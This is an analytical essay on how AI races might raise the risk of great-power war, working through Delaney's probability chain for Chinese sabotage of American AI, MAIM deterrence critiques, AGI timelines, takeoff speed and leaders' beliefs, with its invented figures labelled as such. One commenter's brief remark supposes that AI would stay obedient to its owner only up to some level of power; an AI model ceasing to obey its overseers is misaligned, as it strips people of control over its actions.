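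Fear of escalation is a strong reason for China to hold back. China doesn't seem able to launch a long-range missile strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear, so an attack on a data centre could look like the start of a nuclear war. If the United States adds computing power gradually, China also has no obvious moment to act. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that leaders without direct experience of the threat may dismiss it as science fiction. A frightened China could also respond without attacking. Patell and Guest point out that foreign governments might instead develop AI more recklessly to keep up.

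Delaney expects the United States to back down more often than not, since its public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. If China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI. But American leaders might think that conceding would look weak, or that China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" and then done little. They might also move their AI work to hardened underground sites and continue it there.

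### From slower AI to war

The 25% is the chance that sabotage slows AI, not the chance of war. In most cases where sabotage slows AI, the two countries reach a settlement.

The second premise holds only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months, so the first two premises already imply a 42% chance of such a delay. The third premise narrows this to cases where the United States also gives way, so the combined estimate is not quite the chance of a delay. Delaney means his conclusion to include cases where threats alone make the United States hold back, but his second premise excludes them because it requires successful attacks.

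The more dangerous branch, in which the United States does not back down, has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%. The chance of reaching war this way is lower, because the United States could instead repair the damage, protect its data centres better, impose sanctions or hack China in return. One commenter on Delaney's original post thinks sabotage could even help contain a conflict, because Americans who wanted a wider war would have to explain why retaliating with quiet cyberattacks was not enough.

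Two more steps lead from this branch to war. One country has to use armed force openly against the other's territory or forces, and the fighting has to become large-scale. If these steps had probabilities of 30% and 50% (both invented), the chance of war would be 0.168 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 2.5%.

The chance of those last steps depends heavily on the kind of attack. Delaney lists possible attacks, starting with hacking and including assassinating researchers, firing missiles at data centres and exploding nuclear weapons high above the United States to burn out electronics. The reader gives a 90% chance that China would be worried enough to act. If it is, the reader gives a 95% chance of milder attacks but only a 20% chance of direct strikes, and a 30% chance that the United States would not back down.

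Suppose that every direct strike follows a milder campaign. The reader's numbers then imply a 20% chance that the United States refuses to back down after mild attacks alone, and a 5% chance that it refuses after direct strikes. If the chance of war is 2% in the first situation and 40% in the second (again invented), the total chance of war is about 2.4%. Direct strikes account for more than four-fifths of that total, although they are much rarer.

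### What the chain leaves out

Delaney does not estimate the chance that the United States bids for sole possession of ASI. If that chance were 50%, the 17% branch would shrink to about 8%. He doesn't set a date either, so we can't convert his figures into a yearly rate or compare them with a forecast for 2035.

The six-month rule excludes some of the events that matter most for war. Suppose China has a 75% chance of attacking, and an attack has an 80% chance of causing a six-month delay, which gives the 60% in the second premise. The chain leaves out the other 15%, in which China attacks without causing that delay, but a missile strike that misses could start a war just as easily as one that hits. The rule also excludes theft, because copying an American model would help China catch up without delaying the United States. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably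 won't work*, a reader defending MAIM argues that theft is a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries.

Countries other than China could attack. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason to, because it has little hope of competing in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country in this position might choose outright preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their best models. The United States could also attack a Chinese project.

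China might also attack because of a false alarm. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes two ways monitoring can fail. A government may miss a real advance until its rival is dominant, or mistake normal activity for a threat and sabotage a harmless project. The second error can lead to war even if the United States makes no bid for ASI.

The peaceful branch may not stay peaceful. Delaney warns that, after an agreed slowdown, either country might try to develop ASI in secret, especially if it couldn't verify that the other was complying. If the other country discovered the attempt, the chain would restart, probably with less trust on both sides.

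### How far the inputs can move the result

Small disagreements about each step produce a large disagreement about the product. The table shows how moving an input by 0.2 changes the estimate for the branch where the United States refuses to back down.

| Input | Value used | Branch if 0.2 lower | Branch if 0.2 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power | 0.7 | 12% | 22% |
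| China's attacks delay American AI | 0.6 | 11% | 22% |
| The United States does not back down | 0.4 | 8% | 25% |
| All three together | – | 4% | 43% |

Changes of 0.2 are not extreme, since Delaney gives the first premise 70% and one reader who replied to him gives it 90%. Another reader is significantly more sceptical than Delaney, and pictures elderly party officials whose technology companies can always assure them that China is only slightly behind.

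The final step affects the product most because its probability is the smallest, so a change of 0.2 is half its value. If each input were equally likely to be anywhere in its range and the errors were independent, the product would usually be between about 10% and 23%. The full range from 4% to 43% matters when the same bias affects every step. For example, someone who generally expects governments to stay calm will lower all three probabilities.

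### Too many steps and missing routes

A common objection to chains is that adding steps makes almost anything look unlikely, a mistake sometimes called the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose an analyst replaces the 60% for China's attacks with five smaller steps, in which China detects the American bid, decides to act, finds suitable targets, gets past their defences and does six months' worth of damage. If each step is given 80%, which sounds generous, the product is only 33%. For the product to be 60%, each step would need about 90%.

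People usually set the probability of a later step too low because they forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. A government that had detected the bid and decided to attack would almost certainly have chosen targets already, so the probability of the third step should be much higher than 80%. One way to catch this error is to estimate the probability of the whole group of steps directly and compare it with the product. If the two differ a lot, at least one estimate is wrong.

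Leaving out routes to war also makes the estimate too low, however accurate the conditional probabilities are. A chain that estimates the probability of a successful Chinese attack leaves out failed attacks, false alarms and Russian strikes. The only way to correct this is to estimate those routes separately and add their probabilities, without counting any war twice.

Leaving out a necessary step makes the product too high, so an analyst can't assume that every chain gives too low an estimate. Adding the missing American bid lowers the probability of Delaney's branch, but including the other attackers raises the total probability of war.

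### One belief behind several steps

Delaney describes his premises as largely independent and multiplies their probabilities. Multiplying also works for dependent steps, as long as each probability is conditional on the steps before it. But an analyst may mistakenly estimate how likely each step is in general, without assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The reader whose numbers appear above expects the steps to be very highly correlated.

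*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) shows how this correlation could arise. People who want the United States to race for ASI assume that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both are true, China has as much reason to stop an American project as the United States has to build one.

They find only three conditions under which the United States could race without a significant risk of great-power war. China might not realize what ASI means, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to race against. The United States might hide its project, but China could probably detect it from its energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements. Or China might think it was likely enough to win, but that would require a dangerously close race that left no time for safety.

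In this argument, nuclear weapons don't fully remove the danger. China might judge that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war, since both sides would want to avoid a nuclear one. If China expected ASI to end its security permanently, it might prefer the risk of attacking to waiting.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that both governments come to see ASI as decisive. The invented numbers below show how much this shared belief can change the product. They average to exactly the values used for the 17% branch.

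| Step | If ASI looks decisive | If it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| China's attacks delay American AI | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| The United States does not back down | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| All three happen | 48% | 3% | 26% |

Multiplying the average values gives 17%, but the chance that all three steps happen is 26%. The correct conditional probabilities for the second and third steps in this example are 69% and 53%, not 60% and 40%. Learning that China has attacked makes it more likely that both governments see ASI as decisive, and so more likely that the United States refuses to stop.

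Correlation can also lower the result. If the United States were more willing to back down when ASI looked decisive, because it would take Chinese threats more seriously, the 0.6 and 0.2 in the third row would swap. The chance of all three steps happening would then be about 13%.

The American bid depends on the same belief. In Katzke and Futerman's example of a trust dilemma, each country gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will show restraint with probability p expects 10p from restraint and 1 + p from racing. Restraint is better whenever p is above 1/9, so even slight trust would prevent a bid. If racing alone were worth 9.9 instead of 2, each country would need to be about 91% sure that the other would show restraint.

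*Superintelligence Strategy* and its critics mostly discuss attacks, but the same assumption of domination can change a model of deterrence. In the nuclear version of the game in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where I is the cost of acting, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. If I is 10 and D is 500, the prize must exceed about 67 when π is 0.9 and 520 when π is 0.5. In the AGI version, the winner dominates the loser in every domain, so there is no retaliation to fear and holding back brings no safety.

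That result applies to winning the race, not to an attack on an unfinished project. Until the project succeeds, its owner's nuclear weapons can still deter an attacker. An analyst who accepts the assumption of domination therefore has reason to raise the probability of a race and of a motive to attack, but not to ignore the fear of retaliation.

### Expectations about the last step

The chain lists events in order, but governments act on what they expect to happen later. Delaney accepts that China will be less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. The United States may not race openly if it expects that China would attack and that it would then have to give way itself. Changing only the last probability can therefore give the wrong answer.

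Suppose the chance that China attacks and causes the required delay rises linearly with China's estimate of the chance that the United States will back down, from 30% if China is certain it won't to 80% if China is certain it will. These numbers are invented, but they match the chain when China's estimate is 60%, because the chance of a successful attack is then also 60%.

Suppose the chance that the United States refuses to back down doubles from 40% to 80%. If nothing else changed, the branch's probability would double from 17% to 34%. But if China noticed the change, its chance of a successful attack would fall to 40%, and the branch's probability would rise only to 22%. If refusal were certain, the branch's probability would be slightly lower, at 21%.

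The danger is greatest if China misjudges American resolve. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that the United States will back down when the true chance is 20%, its chance of a successful attack is 70%, and the branch reaches 39%. So a chain needs to include both the actual chance that the United States would back down and China's estimate of that chance.

### Are the threats credible?

Several researchers doubt that threats of sabotage would work at all. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a critique that Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) wrote for RAND, appeared soon after MAIM did. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats the critique's main objections and proposes an alternative based on restraint and resilience.

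One of their objections is that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced AI requires data centres too large and hot to hide underground easily, that most AI companies have very lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The two sides are partly discussing different goals, because destroying a country's AI industry would mean hitting hundreds of targets, while delaying its leading project by six months might not.

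RAND's critics also doubt that intelligence would be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for an attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that the proposal doesn't yet meet the standard conditions for deterrence, which include a clear red line and a believable threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research is a usable red line, because most projections have it taking months or years to produce ASI. They also argue that vague threats can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no one has used a cyberattack to shut down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons not to try.

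Even a believable threat might not stop the United States from trying to build ASI. If it would lose the project whether it gave in or was punished, it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that threats can still push it towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. This seems right, but their response still allows for the United States continuing, which is the branch that can lead to war.

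Mazarr is most worried that MAIM would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side constantly looked for signs that it was time to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to ASI dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair defence of their policy, but it doesn't lower the estimated risk of war, which has to include the danger whatever its source.

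The same criticism can affect different steps in opposite ways. If sabotage is unlikely to work, China has less reason to try it, which lowers the second probability, but the United States also has less reason to back down. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. That could discourage China from hacking an AI project, but it would make the consequences worse if China hacked one anyway.

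Protecting AI projects has a similar double effect. Frelinger and Mueller want a more resilient AI industry so that attacks achieve less. However, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on threats of missile attack. To use invented figures, if protection cut the chance of any attack from 60% to 25% but raised the share that are missile strikes from 10% to 40%, the chance of a missile strike would rise from 6% to 10%. Good enough protection might deter missile strikes too, but an estimate that counted all attacks alike would miss a possible rise in missile strikes.

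Mazarr argues more broadly that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so China will never face a single moment of defeat. If he is right, the probability of the first premise should be much lower than 70%. He accepts that leaders who wrongly expected a sudden change could still attack.

### A better-specified chain

A more useful chain would state a deadline, define war and include more than one route to it. Suppose we want to estimate the chance that an attack on an AI project starts a great-power war by the end of 2035. We could count a conflict as war if the armed forces of two great powers fight each other directly and at least 1,000 people die in battle within a year.

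We should exclude attacks made during a war already under way, because otherwise we would attribute to AI a war that began over something else. For example, Delaney notes that strikes on American data centres would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan.

Next, we divide the possibilities by who first makes a serious attack on a rival's AI project, and why. Only one attack can come first, so the branches don't overlap and we can add their probabilities. An attack counts whether or not it delays the project. All the numbers below are invented.

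| First attack | Chance by end of 2035 | Chance it leads to war | Chance of war by this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, facing a real American bid and expecting to lose nearly all its power | 8% | 6% | 0.48% |
| China, facing a real bid but only trying to keep up | 4% | 2% | 0.08% |
| China, mistaking ordinary work for a bid | 3% | 6% | 0.18% |
| The United States, against a Chinese project | 5% | 10% | 0.50% |
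| Russia, against an American or Chinese project | 3% | 5% | 0.15% |
| All routes | 23% | – | about 1.4% |

Each number in the second column is the product of a few conditional probabilities. The 8% is a 40% chance that the United States bids for sole possession of ASI by 2035, times a 50% chance that China then expects to lose nearly all its power, times a 40% chance that it attacks before anyone else does. The false-alarm figure is a 60% chance of no American bid times a 5% chance that China attacks anyway. The 6% chance of war is a 15% chance that either side openly uses armed force times a 40% chance that the fighting then reaches the threshold.

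An analyst who followed only the first route would estimate the risk at about 0.5% and miss nearly two-thirds of the total. An American attack contributes the most risk in this example, but Delaney's chain doesn't include one.

Estimating the routes separately also shows where better evidence would help most. Raising the chance of an American bid from 40% to 70% increases the total only to about 1.7%, because it doesn't affect American or Russian attacks and makes false alarms less likely. Doubling the chance that an attack leads to war doubles the total to 2.8%. Great powers already hack each other without going to war, which supports a low estimate of the chance that a cyberattack leads to war, but there is no comparable record for missile strikes on a nuclear power's data centres.

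## How do AGI arrival dates and takeoff speed change the estimate?

An estimate that breaks the path to a preventive war into steps includes the chance that some country can build a dominant AI before the forecast period ends. If AI makes war more likely mainly around the time AGI arrives, an estimate for the next ten years depends heavily on whether AGI arrives in that period. One way to account for this is to estimate the chance of war for each possible arrival year, then average the results, weighting each by the probability that AGI arrives that year.

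### A weighted sum over arrival years

Suppose that war has a hazard rate of h in ordinary years, and that AGI multiplies the rate by m during a window of a few years around its arrival. If k years of that window fall within a forecast covering n years, the chance of war is

1 − (1 − h)^(n − k) × (1 − mh)^k.

The estimate is the sum of this expression over all possible arrival years, with the value for each year multiplied by the probability that AGI arrives that year. If AGI never arrives, or arrives too late to affect the forecast, k is 0 and only the ordinary rate applies.

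At Stephen Clare's baseline of 0.55% a year, the chance of war in ten years is 5.4%. If AGI tripled the annual risk for four years, all within that decade, the chance would be 9.5%, so AGI would add 4.1 percentage points (both the tripling and the four years are invented). If there were only an even chance that those four years fell within the decade, and otherwise none of them did, the weighted average would be 7.4%, and AGI would add about two points.

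Multiplying the chance of arrival by the extra yearly risk and the number of years gives a quick check. Here the result is 0.5 × 1.1 × 4 = 2.2 percentage points, slightly above the exact figure.

The calculation also assumes that the whole window falls within the forecast period. Suppose instead that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2036, and that the window opens in the year it arrives. The total chance of arrival is still 50%, but if AGI arrives in 2035, only two of the four dangerous years fall within the forecast period. Across all the possible arrival dates, AGI adds 1.8 percentage points.

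### How long the danger lasts and when it starts

When the whole window falls within the forecast, AGI adds 8.1 points if the window lasts eight years instead of four, and 2.1 if it lasts two. A short, severe period can add as much risk as a long, mild one, since two years at five times the ordinary rate, four at three times and eight at double all add about 4.1 points. People who disagree about which of these is most likely may therefore agree on the total.

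The window's start date can matter even more. Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether the greatest danger lies in the ambiguous years before AGI or in the race itself. Burdette and Demelash find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, which would put at least some of the danger after AGI arrives. The table shows how many percentage points AGI adds to the risk of war from 2027 to 2036, again assuming the rate triples for four years.

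| Dangerous years | AGI in 2027 | AGI in 2032 | AGI in 2037 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four before arrival | 0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Two before arrival and two from then on | 2.1 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| Four from arrival on | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0 |

If the danger comes during the approach to AGI, AGI that arrives in 2037 can add as much risk to this decade as AGI that arrives in 2032. An analyst who counts only arrivals before the decade ends would miss that risk. On the same assumption, if AGI arrives in 2027, the dangerous years were 2023 to 2026, which passed without a great-power war.

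### Current forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. Some of the latest arrival dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it did, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, was 2047.

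Those years are all conditional on AGI arriving this century, so they can't go directly into the weighted sum. If we treat the medians as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2039 is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November post from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect much faster progress. They think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it entirely than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their largest single reason is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that the pace of AI progress at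 Anthropic has roughly doubled.

Between these extremes, the forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was April 2033 in February 2026.

The two forecasts use different definitions, but this doesn't explain most of the gap between their dates. The survey defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone sets a higher standard of performance, because the AI must be better than top experts at virtually all tasks, yet the project's forecast is decades earlier. The survey's wording does make its date later, because it asks when most of its panel will agree that AGI exists.

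Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, offers some evidence about which group to trust. He scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He cites a December 2024 survey in which more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

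The institute's panel may also have been too cautious. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

This is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but the record doesn't show by how much. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far. The economic and military growth that a government fears in its rival may therefore come later than a forecast of AI capabilities suggests.

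The short forecasts are also unstable. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August he gave even odds that the superhuman researcher, a more demanding milestone, would arrive before 2029. In November he and his colleagues all expected it in 2027.

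The next table compares how much risk AGI adds under the survey's dates and under early dates. The early dates give a 90% chance of AGI by 2039, 95% by 2050 and 97% by 2065. These percentages are invented, but someone who agreed with the AI Futures Project might choose similar ones. As before, the rate triples for four years after AGI arrives.

| Forecast from 2027 to the end of | Chance of war without AGI | Added with the survey's dates | Added with early dates |
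|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 6.9% | 0.8 points | 3.6 points |
| 2050 | 12.4% | 1.5 points | 3.6 points |
| 2065 | 19.4% | 2.1 points | 3.4 points |

These figures count a full four years for every arrival, so they are slightly too high. With the survey's dates, AGI's contribution grows as the forecast period gets longer, while with early dates nearly all of it comes before 2039. The choice of arrival dates therefore matters most for the next decade or so. Moving all the survey's dates ten years earlier would roughly double AGI's contribution by 2039, to about 1.5 points.

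Before choosing a forecast, an analyst has to decide which milestone would alarm a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja propose automated AI research as the red line for sabotage. If governments accept that red line and the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, the dangerous years could start in 2027, even if most of the institute's panel doesn't agree that AGI exists until the 2040s.

### Fast and slow takeoff

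An early essay, *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, compares fast and slow takeoff using two imaginary states, the Hegemon and the Challenger. Each wants as much power relative to the other as it can get and would fully control any AGI it built.

In a fast takeoff, whichever state gets AGI first gains a decisive and permanent lead. If the Hegemon is first, the Challenger is too weak to stop it. If the Challenger is about to be first, the Hegemon would like to attack, but fear of nuclear retaliation holds it back. Once the takeoff is over, nobody can resist the winner. The essay concludes that a fast takeoff would probably make war less likely, though it is pessimistic about what the winner might do with its power.

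In a slow takeoff, several states have AGIs of similar ability. A small lead gives its holder little reason to strike, and AI might eventually help defenders more than attackers. However, states might not know how capable rival AGIs were or be able to detect their intrusions, which would make agreements hard to enforce and war more likely.

The essay also uses Samuel Huntington's 1958 argument that races for better weapons are less likely to end in war than races for more weapons, because a breakthrough can change who is ahead. This argument only partly fits AI, because countries also compete over how much computing power they have, and in a fast takeoff the first breakthrough would permanently settle who is ahead.

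The argument that a fast takeoff would bring peace has two weaknesses. First, the essay assumes that a Challenger that falls behind can't strike, but a weaker nuclear power could still attack data centres and rely on its nuclear weapons to limit the response. Elsewhere, the essay relies on this same deterrent to protect the Challenger. Second, the peace it describes begins only after the takeoff, when one side has already won. The essay also warns that one side would know much more about its own capabilities than the other side would, making miscalculation likely.

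Suppose AGI arrives after five years and makes war impossible from then on. With a baseline risk of 0.55% a year, the chance of war over ten years would fall from 5.4% to about 2.7% if fear of AGI didn't raise the risk before it arrived. If fear triples the annual rate in the last two years before arrival, the ten-year chance is 4.9%, and if it raises the rate fivefold, the chance is 7.0%. An increase to about 3.5 times the baseline rate would leave the ten-year chance unchanged. If Fearon is right that AGI won't defeat nuclear deterrence, war remains possible after the takeoff, and the case for a lower risk is much weaker.

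A commenter on the essay disputes its assumption that AGI will obey its owner. The commenter expects AI to stay obedient only up to some level of power, and thinks competing states will keep taking slightly more risk to avoid falling behind. If so, AI could cause a catastrophe before the race leads to war. That would reduce the chance of war without making anyone safer, so an analyst should report the two risks separately.

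Takeoff speed may have its largest effect on war somewhere between the extremes. Delaney points out that if takeoff is too fast, China may be caught by surprise, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive lead. He thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. For a preventive attack to make sense, the rival has to see the takeoff in time and expect the lead to be decisive. The first becomes more likely as takeoff slows down, and the second becomes less likely. With invented numbers, the chance of both might look like this:

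| Length of takeoff | Rival notices in time | Lead looks decisive, if noticed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Three months | 35% | 85% | 30% |
| One year | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Five years | 95% | 25% | 24% |
| Twenty years | 100% | 5% | 5% |

If war followed in one in ten of the cases where both conditions held, a one-year takeoff would add 4.9 points to the risk, and a two-week or twenty-year takeoff would add about 0.5. News that takeoff will be faster than expected could therefore raise or lower the estimate. An analyst unsure of the speed has to average the risks at each possible speed, not the speeds themselves. Someone who thinks takeoff will last either two weeks or twenty years should add only about 0.5 points, even though a takeoff of intermediate length would add far more.

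Most current forecasts fall near the dangerous middle. In one simple model that Lifland and colleagues use, reaching superintelligence takes about a year if AI can keep improving itself through better software alone. The AI 2027 scenario, an influential forecast written as a story, also has about a year between fully automated coding and superintelligence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the same takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

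Theft could make a lead look less decisive at any takeoff speed. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, and perhaps the model itself. Delaney agrees that theft could let China follow closely, but notes that China might not be able to compete even with the same model if it had less computing power. In the table, if theft lowered the chance that a one-year lead looks decisive from 70% to 40%, the chance of both conditions would fall from 49% to 28%.

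The pattern also depends on the rival waiting to respond until it can see a takeoff. A government that expected a two-week takeoff next year could attack now, before any signs of it appear. Very fast takeoff is safer only if rivals don't expect it, which depends on what their leaders believe about AI.

### Forecasts of war given AGI

The simplest way to fill in the weighted sum would be to ask forecasters for the chance of great-power war if AGI arrives by a given date and if it doesn't. Neither Metaculus nor the Forecasting Research Institute appears to have published such a pair of forecasts.

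The closest forecast comes from the Metaculus question used earlier to derive a factor, "Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?" In December 2024 the forecast was 10%, with a spread from 3% to 20%. The question doesn't fix an arrival date for AGI, so someone who expects it in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 are forecasting for different periods. There is also no matching question for a world without AGI.

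The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) compares slow and rapid AI progress by 2030, but for a different outcome than great-power war. Experts estimated the chance, in each scenario, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

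| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The fivefold increase by 2050 is not a valid AI multiplier for war, because most great-power wars would kill far less than a tenth of humanity and many AI catastrophes would involve no war. The survey's design is still the right one to copy, since the same people answered for both scenarios.

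AI could make it easier to ask the missing questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, but its first open problem is whether they can make conditional forecasts. There is also reason to think that the hazard rates for war in the weighted sum are even less reliable than the AGI arrival dates. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* and finds that its technical predictions held up while most of its political and geopolitical ones did not.

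### War can also change when AGI arrives

Even a good pair of conditional forecasts would not measure AGI's effect on war, because war also affects AGI development. An invasion or blockade of Taiwan could cut off the chips that AI companies need. *Long list of AI questions* proposes estimating the damage by asking how much less computing power a dollar would buy one, two, five and ten years after an invasion than it would have bought otherwise.

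War could also bring AGI forward if governments spent heavily on military research. The play-money prediction market *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* gives an 18% chance that a war would bring AGI sooner overall. One commenter there argues that the war would probably be too short for the research to make up for the lost chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* treats an American–Chinese conflict as something that could change who has the most advanced AI by 2035.

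International tension can also speed up AI development even without a war. A government that fears its rival may put more money into AI and take more risks with it, and the same fear makes war more likely.

Either effect can produce a misleading conditional forecast. The table shows two invented sets of futures up to 2036. In both, the overall chance of war is 10% and AGI has no effect on it.

In the first set of futures, war comes early and delays AGI, so AGI arrives by 2036 in 60% of peaceful futures but only 20% of those with a war. In the second, half the futures are tense, with a 16% chance of war and an 80% chance of AGI. The other half are calm, with a 4% chance of war and a 40% chance of AGI.

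| | War delays AGI | Tension speeds up AGI |
|---|---|---|
| War and AGI | 2% | 7.2% |
| War but no AGI | 8% | 2.8% |
| AGI but no war | 54% | 52.8% |
| Neither | 36% | 37.2% |
| Chance of war given AGI | 3.6% | 12% |
| Chance of war given no AGI | 18.2% | 7% |

Someone who saw only the last two rows would wrongly conclude from the first set that AGI prevents most wars, and from the second that it adds five points to the risk. If a real forecaster had both effects in mind, the errors might partly cancel, but the two answers alone wouldn't be enough to tell by how much.

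Better wording can remove much of the first error. A survey could ask forecasters to suppose that AGI arrives in 2030 and that no great-power war has begun by then, and to estimate the chance that one begins in the next four years. It could then ask for the chance over the same four years if AGI is still far off in 2030. Because both questions would assume no war before 2030, an early war could no longer affect the comparison by delaying AGI.

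To remove the second error, forecasters need to give separate answers for tense and calm futures. In the example, the chance of war is 16% in tense futures and 4% in calm ones, with or without AGI, so the false effect disappears.

Wars that delay AGI distort the weighted sum less, because war is too rare to change arrival dates much. In the first set of futures, the possibility of war lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 60% to 56%. If AGI triples a 0.55% hazard rate for four years, using 56% instead of 60% reduces AGI's contribution to the sum only from 2.5 percentage points to 2.3.

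Ignoring tension causes a larger error, because tension raises the hazard rate in the same futures where AGI is most likely. Suppose the ordinary hazard rate is 0.88% a year in tense futures and 0.22% in calm ones, which still averages 0.55%. Suppose also that AGI triples whichever rate applies. Calculating each case separately and then averaging gives a contribution of 2.9 points, compared with 2.5 from using a single average rate and a 60% chance of AGI.

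## Why model what leaders believe about AGI and not only what AI can do?

A government that attacks to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage has to act before the advantage exists. Its leaders must rely on what they expect AI to do, and they may be wrong. If Fearon is right that AGI can't defeat nuclear deterrence, any preventive war over a decisive advantage would be based on a false belief.

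RAND exercises show on a small scale how beliefs about AGI can change decisions. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on how they defined AGI. Advice in an exercise is only weak evidence of what a president would do, and an aggressive response need not mean war.

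### Belief and reality

The table below shows the four ways a rival's expectations can match or differ from what AI would really do. All percentages are invented.

| | The rival's leaders expect a decisive advantage | The rival's leaders don't expect one |
|---|---|---|
| AI would give one | Attack over a real threat: 10% of futures, 12% chance of war | No attack despite a real threat: 10% of futures, 2% chance of war |
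| AI would not give one | Needless war over a false fear: 20% of futures, 9% chance of war | Ordinary rivalry: 60% of futures, 1% chance of war |

The total chance of war is 3.8%. False fears account for 1.8 percentage points of that, more than real threats do, because they occur in twice as many futures. An analyst who asked only whether AI could give a decisive advantage would miss almost half the risk.

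War is unlikely when leaders overlook a real threat, but the outcome may still be terrible for them, because their rival can then dominate them without fighting.

Correcting every mistake leaders make would lower the total risk only to 3.2%. Removing false fears would lower it by 1.6 percentage points, but alerting leaders to threats they had overlooked would raise it by one point. Clark describes the dilemma this creates for AI policy specialists. Governments that understand powerful AI can prepare for it, but Burdette and Demelash find that expectations of explosive growth raise the odds of attack.

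The leading state can be mistaken too. If its leaders wrongly believed that their AI could find and destroy every enemy missile, they might start a war that they expected to win with few losses. The table covers only the rival's beliefs, so an analyst would need a second table for the leading state's.

### The threshold for attack

A simple model turns a belief into a decision. Let p be the chance, as a leader sees it, that a rival's AI will ruin their country if they do nothing. Let L be the loss from that ruin, C the expected cost of a war, and e the chance that an attack would prevent the ruin. The leader attacks if

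p > C / (eL).

This is Patell and Guest's rule with one addition, the chance that an attack fails.

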